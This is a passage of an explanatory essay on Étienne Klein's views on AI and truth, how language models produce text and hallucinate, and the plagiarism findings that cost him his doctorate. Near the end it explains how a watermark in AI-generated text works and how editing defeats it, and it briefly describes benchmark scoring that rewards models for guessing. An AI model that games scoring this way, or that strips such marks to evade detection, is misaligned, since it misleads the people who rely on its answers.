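ChatGPT came out in November 2022, two years after the essay, and Klein's remarks on generative AI begin later still. On 24 January 2024 the French telecoms company Orange published a video interview with him. Orange's *Will AI enhance or distort our ‘vie de l’esprit’?* (2024) introduces him as a "self-confessed non-expert", which is consistent with his warnings about people who speak outside their field. He asks which decisions people should hand over to AI and how to make sure that everyone can still tell true from false, and he wants a public debate on both questions. Orange's page does not mention the essay, but Klein makes a similar distinction there, in which citizens decide what to do with a technology but do not vote on what is true.

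That September he gave a lecture at the Académie des technologies, of which he has been a member since 2012. He argues in the transcript, *La technologie éloigne-t-elle de la culture scientifique ?* (Klein and Friedel, 2025), that technology hides the science behind it. Denis Diderot and Jean d'Alembert, the editors of the eighteenth-century *Encyclopédie*, expected people to learn the principles behind machines by becoming familiar with them. Klein thinks the opposite happened, because the more complex a device is, the simpler it tends to be to use. He cites a 2021 test in which only 22% of pupils entering secondary school could place a fraction on a number line, compared with 89% some years before. The pupils who failed were just as good with their smartphones as those who passed.

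The lecture announcement applies the point to ChatGPT, which people use without knowing how it works. Klein had made the same argument to Gaudot in June 2022, using mobile phones as the example, so he did not develop it with AI in mind. Albert Einstein said in 1930 that people who use technology without understanding it should be as ashamed as a cow that knows no botany, but Klein calls this indefensible because nobody can be competent in everything.

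In the same lecture he borrows the phrase "the force of the false" from the Italian writer Umberto Eco. He says there is only one true message on a given subject, while people copy and vary the false ones until they look popular and therefore credible. He also describes students who raise a hand to dispute a scientific result because it does not match what they feel. He reuses the essay's example of falling bodies but does not mention the essay. He puts the drop in French trust in science at 22 points, after putting it at 20 in 2022.

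His best-known line on AI, "AI is not intelligent, it mimics intelligence", comes from a Radio Classique interview on 4 April 2025 and was used as the broadcast's title. He was there to present another book, *Les transports physiques*. According to a summary by Video Highlight, *Intelligence artificielle : «L'IA n'est pas intelligente, elle mime l'intelligence»*, he said that talking to ChatGPT gives people the illusion of an intelligent partner. He also said that he had first seen AI as a tool for managing data, but that it had since shown remarkable abilities. He repeated the contrast between lying and indifference to truth, and cited a 1943 remark, presumably by the philosopher Alexandre Koyré, about technical progress in the service of lies.

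He also asked whether a system that learns from huge amounts of data could have arrived at Galileo's law that all bodies fall at the same rate in a vacuum. Galileo had never observed a vacuum, and his claim contradicted what everyone could see.

A year later he sounded less categorical about intelligence. On 22 May 2026 the French weekly Marianne published an interview with him, conducted before a philosophy festival in Saint-Émilion. Ground News' *Étienne Klein* (2026) gives the headline as "Any Definition of Intelligence Must Be Flexible". If so, whether AI is intelligent or only mimics intelligence depends partly on the definition chosen, and he would have to defend the definition behind his flat denial of 2025. On 20 June a contributor to a French citizen-journalism site posted a video of a talk by Klein. AgoraVox's *Etienne Klein* (2026) presents it under the question of how to think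 in the age of AI, though the talk may be older than the post.

These remarks are therefore connected to *Le goût du vrai* mostly by theme. Klein carried over his concerns about confident ignorance and distrust of truth, but he did not apply the essay's argument to AI step by step.

### How a language model produces text

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

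P(w₁, ..., wₙ) = P(w₁) · P(w₂ | w₁) · ... · P(wₙ | w₁, ..., wₙ₋₁)

where wᵢ is the i-th token and the vertical bar means "given". During training, engineers have a computer adjust billions of numbers inside the model, so that it gives higher probabilities to the tokens that really do come next in a vast collection of human writing.

This formula has no term for truth. The model often gets things right because people write that Paris is the capital of France far more often than they write that Lyon is. But the training text may contain an obscure person's birthday only once, or never. The probabilities of the possible dates must still add up to 100%, so the program can produce a hallucination, a false date printed in the same assured style as a correct one.

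In *IA générative & mésinformation*, a report for the Académie des technologies to which Klein contributed, Curien, Biernat and colleagues (2024) write that the model continues a text in the most plausible way, and that the link to truth weakens when even the most plausible continuation is not plausible enough. They conclude that generative AI is by construction a potential source of misinformation, whatever its makers and users intend. Their explanation covers errors that come from gaps in the training text, but not errors that are common in it. A model may give a high probability to "heavy bodies fall faster" because so many people have written it.

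Companies also train models after this first stage, using people's ratings of answers and problems that a program can mark, and many systems now look things up before they answer. Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that the marking itself encourages guesses. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the best guess has a probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing always pays. If a wrong answer cost c points, guessing would pay only when

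p > c / (1 + c)

With a penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer, guessing makes sense only when the guess is more than 75% likely to be right. As Klein described it, French television in the spring of 2020 rewarded its guests in much the same way.

### Does it matter if AI only mimics intelligence?

It matters for some questions, such as whether a chatbot understands its user, but even there the answer is open to dispute. In slides for the French agricultural research institute INRAE, the computer scientist Thomas Schiex puts a question mark after the claim that such systems understand nothing, and gives the example of explaining why a joke is funny.

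An answer can be true even if whatever produced it understands nothing. A pocket calculator gives correct sums without understanding arithmetic. Klein's essay implies the same, because if truth does not depend on how many people believe a claim, it does not depend on what produced the claim either. Rejecting an answer because a machine wrote it is the reverse of ipsedixitism, the error of accepting a claim because of who made it.

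The origin of a claim affects whether someone is justified in believing it. A user who copies a date from a chatbot that often gets dates wrong may believe the correct date, but would not know it in the sense Klein relies on. To know it, the user needs either evidence that the chatbot is reliable on such questions or a way to check the answer.

Lean gives mathematics a very good way to check proofs. It is a computer language in which a person or an AI system writes out a statement and every step of its proof. A small program called the kernel then tests whether each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and the earlier steps, and rejects the proof if any step fails. The test is the same whether a famous mathematician or a language model wrote the proof. An early example of an AI system using Lean is Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which in July 2024 solved three of the six problems from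 that year's International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs that Lean checked.

People still have to trust Lean's kernel, which is short enough for experts to examine closely. They also have to check that the formal statement means what its author says it means, because Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. But reading the statement and its definitions is usually much less work than checking a long proof, and nobody has to decide whether the model was thinking. AlphaProof also has some bearing on Klein's question about Galileo. The Olympiad problems were new, so the system could not simply repeat a solution it had seen, although solving a set problem is a much smaller feat than guessing a law of nature.

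The method also does not quite fit Klein's view that scientists should call something true only after an open debate between opponents. Once mathematicians agree on what a formal statement means, the kernel can determine whether the proof is valid before they debate it.

Most of the claims that worried Klein in 2020, such as the claim that hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19, are ones no program can deduce from axioms. Researchers have to give the drug to patients and compare the results, and if an AI system writes that it works, a reader needs to see the trials. Schiex likewise contrasts mathematics with biology when listing what people need in order to verify AI output.

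### The Académie des technologies on false information

Klein's academy has also studied how false information affects people. For its 2024 report, a working group of about thirty members met monthly from July 2023 to September 2024 and interviewed some fifteen experts. Curien and colleagues agree with Klein that false messages attract more attention than true ones. But they write that a massive invasion of falsehoods has not been established, and that researchers still know little about whether exposure to disinformation changes people's attitudes. They are more cautious than Klein, who said without qualification in his September 2024 lecture that the false is more powerful than the true.

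One of their six proposals is a public observatory that would regularly test popular language models for what they call an implicit "editorial line", meaning the biases that come from the training data and method. Another would require large platforms to display an "artificiality score" on their most viral content, giving the probability that AI generated it and the probability that automated accounts spread it. Neither figure measures whether the content is true. Klein's false chorizo tweet would have scored low on both, and a correct, Lean-checked proof by a language model would score high on the first.

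In June 2026, the Académie des technologies' *La lutte contre les informations toxiques à l'ère numérique* (2026) defined toxic information as false or manipulative content that can impair people's ability to understand their surroundings and act in their own or the general interest. In a press release of 12 June, the Académie des technologies (2026) contrasted its position with that of the AI company Anthropic, which had called for planning for a possible slowdown or pause in developing some AI technologies. For the academy, the main issue is whether society can keep control of how information spreads online.

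This definition covers more than falsehood. Someone can manipulate people by choosing which accurate statements to show them, and fact-checking each one would not reveal the manipulation. The definition leaves out harmless errors, since a person who mistakes a sausage for a star is wrong about the star but can still look after their own interests.

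## 2016 to 2026: the plagiarism findings and Klein's appeal to ChatGPT

On 30 November 2016 the French weekly L'Express reported that Klein's new biography of Albert Einstein repeated passages from other writers almost word for word, without quotation marks or references. According to Plagiarism Today's *The Long Overdue Downfall of Étienne Klein*, L'Express also traced a column on the science of the perfect free kick to a 1986 book by the physicists Gilles Cohen-Tannoudji and Michel Spiro.

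Chen (陈, 2026), in *博士论文2/3页面涉抄袭，著名物理学家被撤销学位*, covers the affair from there to July 2026. Klein defended the short passages by saying that nobody cites Copernicus when writing that the Earth circles the Sun. He called the longer ones mistakes that he regretted, and blamed muddled notes. L'Express then found seven more cases. In one, Klein had opened a 2013 book on the physicist Ettore Majorana with a reflection on writing as an illness, taken nearly word for word from the philosopher Clément Rosset.

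In 2017, after an independent inquiry for the research ministry, Klein lost his post as head of IHEST, a public institute for the study of science and technology. He kept his job at the atomic energy commission (CEA) and his radio programme, and went on to publish more than ten more books, including *Le goût du vrai*. The philosopher of science Olivier Sartenaer told the journal *Science* that this left a strong impression of cronyism, or at least of indulgence.

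### The thesis

In August 2024, Loris Guémart and Jean Abbiateci, two journalists at the French media-criticism site Arrêt sur images, examined Klein's 1999 doctoral thesis in philosophy of science, on the unity of physics. They searched Google Books for sentences that did not sound like him, then checked the printed originals in libraries. They found unattributed copying on 88 of 429 pages, about a fifth. In *Étienne Klein, une thèse constellée de plagiats*, Guémart describes dozens of copied paragraphs and even whole pages.

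Arrêt sur images' *Les copiés-collés d'Étienne Klein dans sa thèse* (2024) shows the passages side by side with their originals by 22 authors, including the novelist Albert Camus, the Nobel-winning physicist Louis de Broglie and three contributors to the *Encyclopædia Universalis*. Chen reports that the first page alone has two sentences by Camus and four by the philosophers Jean-Michel Besnier and Daniel Parrochia. Sometimes Klein credited one passage correctly, then copied more from the same author a few pages later without credit. He took five pages from the historian of physics Gerald Holton but gave a source for only one fragment.

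Abbiateci later wrote a program, the "Recopilleur", to automate the search. By April 2026 he had identified 69 cases in Klein's work, according to Bon Pote's *Les 100 plagiats d'Étienne Klein* (2026), and the known borrowings ran from 1991 to 2025. Cases found by other people brought the number of copied authors to more than one hundred. In a 2017 lecture, for example, Klein tells his audience, "You see that I'm trying to use fairly neutral themes." This apparently personal remark and the paragraphs around it come from a book by the astrophysicist Marc Lachièze-Rey.

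It is unclear from these findings whether Klein copied any of *Le goût du vrai*. The 2024 inventory covers only the thesis, and none of Chen's examples comes from the essay. But the essay appeared in 2020, within the period of the known borrowings, and Chen's examples are a small part of the total.

### The withdrawal of the doctorate

Université Paris Cité and the CEA's research-integrity officers opened an inquiry a month after the 2024 article. Times Higher Education's *Calls for more transparency after French plagiarism scandal* (2026) describes a 20-month review that ended in November 2025, but such a review would have started before the article that prompted it. Twenty months better matches the length of the whole procedure, from autumn 2024 to the university's decision in June 2026.

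The university has not published its report, but Le Monde, citing an anonymous source, wrote that the investigators had found copying on about two-thirds of the pages. That is more than three times the share the journalists had found. The difference is plausible, since the journalists searched for sentences that seemed out of character, while the university hired specialists. But until the report comes out, outsiders cannot tell whether a page counted because of one copied sentence or because Klein had copied all of it.

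On 11 June 2026 Arrêt sur images reported that the university had withdrawn Klein's doctorate and barred him from enrolling for another. franceinfo's *L'université Paris Cité retire le doctorat du physicien Etienne Klein* (2026) reported this the next day. The university did not announce the withdrawal, but when Arrêt sur images and several other media contacted it, it confirmed that it had taken "individual decisions" and notified Klein of them, according to Puremédias' *Étienne Klein (France Culture) perd son doctorat* (2026). Its president, Édouard Kaminski, pointed out to Science that the university had issued no statement refuting the press reports.

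Klein's employers acted within weeks. On 19 June France Culture's management said that *La Conversation scientifique* would not return the next season, and Satellifacts' *France Culture* (2026) gives the university's decision as the reason. On 2 July Arrêt sur images reported that the CEA had withdrawn his title of research director. A CEA spokesperson declined to discuss details but confirmed to Science that he no longer held it. The title had depended on his *habilitation* (the French qualification to supervise research), which in turn had depended on the doctorate.

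Arnaud Saint-Martin, a member of parliament, asked OPECST, the parliamentary office that assesses science and technology, to remove Klein from its scientific council. He told Times Higher Education that academic and political authorities had treated Klein leniently for years. Michel Dubois, who directs the French Office for Research Integrity, called such withdrawals very rare and asked institutions to explain the outcome of their investigations. Plagiarism Today describes many listeners who thanked Klein and others who called him a fraud.

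### Klein's defence

Klein has given several explanations for the borrowing in his thesis. In August 2024 he apologised on X, saying that he had relied on other people's writing, probably to give himself confidence, and knew he had broken some rules. A year later he posted that academic custom in the 1990s had allowed such borrowing, but deleted the post within hours. On 12 June 2026 he published a four-page statement in which he took full responsibility for his "borrowings" and said he had been convinced that this was the right way to work. Chen notes that he did not use the word "plagiarism" or mention losing the degree.

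His belief is hard to reconcile with what he said in a 2014 radio interview. Recalling his thesis, he said that a doctoral student must check whether anyone has already said the same thing and, if so, cite them. He added that this was how one learned rigour.

The statement's defence starts from the idea that true and well-put sentences carry shared knowledge before they belong to anyone. An anonymous philosopher of science made a similar case to Arrêt sur images, invoking the sixteenth-century essayist Montaigne and complaining that intellectual property pollutes thought. This argument has some merit, since nobody owns the fact that the Earth circles the Sun, and Cohen-Tannoudji himself said that Klein had not needed to cite him in a newspaper column.

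However, a thesis is an examination, and the university awards the degree for the candidate's own work. The copied passages also contain much more than common facts. Camus's sentences about a longing for unity express his own thought in his own words, and L'Express remarked in 2016 that the most personal and literary passages were often not by Klein. Serres (2023), in training slides for French researchers, counts copying even one sentence without its source as plagiarism. Klein could have shared what Camus wrote by putting it in quotation marks.

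Klein also argued that his examiners had congratulated him even though the manuscript contained "a few sentences" by some of them, and that "none took offence". Three of the copied authors did sit on the jury. One of them, Lambros Couloubaritsis, told Arrêt sur images that people who teach or hold seminars together don't always realise what they borrow, and spoke of a kind of scholarly lineage.

Their indulgence does not excuse the copying from the other 19 authors. Jan Willem van Holten, a Dutch physicist from whom Klein had copied a whole page, called it plagiarism and said he had never met Klein or given him permission. The examiners' silence in 1999 does not prove that they saw the copying and approved, because an examiner who had read a correct citation of Holton could easily assume that it covered the later pages too. Stéphanie Ruphy, a philosopher of science at the École normale supérieure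 in Paris, blames the jury for not being vigilant enough. Accepting the thesis because eminent professors accepted it would be ipsedixitism, which Klein had warned against in the essay.

Klein also argues that he has changed his practice since 2016. Later cases contradict this if he means that he stopped copying. The lecture containing Lachièze-Rey's words dates from 2017, and Arrêt sur images reported copied passages in a new book that Gallimard published in 2025. He may nonetheless copy less than he used to. A list of cases cannot settle that, because he has published a great deal and journalists have searched some works harder than others. It would take a comparison of the share of copied text in similar works from before and after 2016.

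Klein then called his critics "zélotes des guillemets" ("quotation-mark zealots") who pursue missing punctuation harder than fake AI-generated papers and real misinformation. His critics may have their priorities wrong, since misinformation about a disease can do more harm than an uncredited paragraph about Einstein, but he still copied the text. Sartenaer told Science that Klein's arguments sent a terrible signal to students and researchers. He thought the university's decision was courageous and might strengthen public trust, since it showed that even a famous person could face consequences.

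### Why a true sentence needs a source

Klein also overlooks what attribution does for readers when he contrasts quotation marks with the fight against falsehood. With a footnote, a reader who doubts a claim about Einstein in the thesis could go to Holton's article, and from there to the letters and papers Holton used. Without one, the reader has only Klein's word and, even if the claim is true, lacks the easiest way to find out what justifies it.

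Hidden copying also makes evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose a careful historian is four times as likely to make a certain claim if it is true as if it is false. If two such historians reach it independently, the evidence in its favour is 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, but if one copied the other, it remains 4 to 1. A reader who finds the same claim in Holton and in Klein, and doesn't know that Klein copied it, will count two independent sources instead of one. Goldman's warning about experts who merely repeat one another applies here, but readers can act on it only if writers name their sources.

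Attribution also lets readers know whose competence they are relying on. Ruphy said that Klein was neither active nor recognised as a peer among philosophers of science, and that it is better to have no academic credentials than to promote ones that do not match one's standing. If Klein had cited his sources in the thesis, readers could have seen how much of the expertise belonged to Holton, Besnier or Parrochia.

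### Generative AI and authorship

In his appeal to ChatGPT, Klein argued that generative AI now rewrites human text on a mass scale and makes it unclear who the author is. On 12 June, Peter Coles, the astrophysicist whose chorizo joke Klein had repeated, was already asking, under the name telescoper, who needs AI when there is Étienne Klein.

Klein has identified a real problem. Poibeau (2026), in *Les mots sans les choses*, also holds that language models make people reconsider what they mean by an author. A model learns from millions of writers, and its output usually does not show which of them shaped a given sentence. Sometimes it reproduces a passage word for word, but more often there is no single original to compare with the new text.

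Klein's thesis presents no such difficulty, because he defended it 23 years before ChatGPT came out and the journalists could put his pages next to the originals. If anything, the comparison with AI strengthens the case for attribution, since readers have fewer ways to check a text whose sources are untraceable.

An author is also responsible for the text. *ChatGPT peut-il être l'auteur d'un article scientifique ?* (Université de Strasbourg, 2026) collects publishers' rules that exclude AI tools from authorship because a tool cannot take responsibility for the work. Springer Nature requires researchers to declare their use of AI. On this view, a person who signs a text written with ChatGPT is responsible for it and must disclose how it was written. Klein had the same duties when he signed his thesis, however much of the wording came from others.

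AI companies have also begun to mark their systems' output. Imperatrice (2026) reports in *En Europe, les textes écrits par ChatGPT pourront bientôt être détectés* that OpenAI will put an invisible signature in text that ChatGPT produces in the European Union. At first, only researchers and specialised bodies will have the detector, and editing the text can obscure the signature.

A method that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023 illustrates how such a mark can work, though OpenAI's may differ. Before each new token, a secret key splits the vocabulary at random into a "green" half and a "red" half, and the program slightly favours green tokens. Ordinary text contains about half green tokens by chance. For a text of n tokens of which g are green, the detector computes

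z = (g − n/2) / (√n / 2)

which measures how far the count lies above chance, in standard deviations. With 130 green tokens out of 200, z is about 4.2, and ordinary text would reach that count less than once in 10,000 tries. If someone replaces half of the tokens, the expected count falls to about 115 or lower. Ordinary text reaches 115 about once in 50 tries, so the detector can no longer be confident.

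Even a perfect mark would identify only the program, not the people whose writing it learned from. A reader checking a marked sentence would still need a source for the claim, as a reader of Klein's thesis does.

### The essay and its author

Klein's conduct does not refute the essay, because the soundness of an argument does not depend on who makes it. Majority opinion cannot make hydroxychloroquine effective, whoever wrote that first, and readers can assess the argument Klein drew from Hume without trusting him. If Abbiateci's program found a copied paragraph in *Le goût du vrai*, another writer would deserve the credit, but the paragraph's reasoning would be no better or worse.

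Klein's conduct damages his standing as a model of truthfulness, the personal virtue he had discussed by drawing on Bernard Williams. A thesis can mislead readers about who did the work even if every statement in it is true. His conduct also matters wherever readers have only his word, as with his story about what his neighbours thought a 95% effective vaccine would do. Readers can check his figures where he cites data, as he did on the fall in French trust in scientists.
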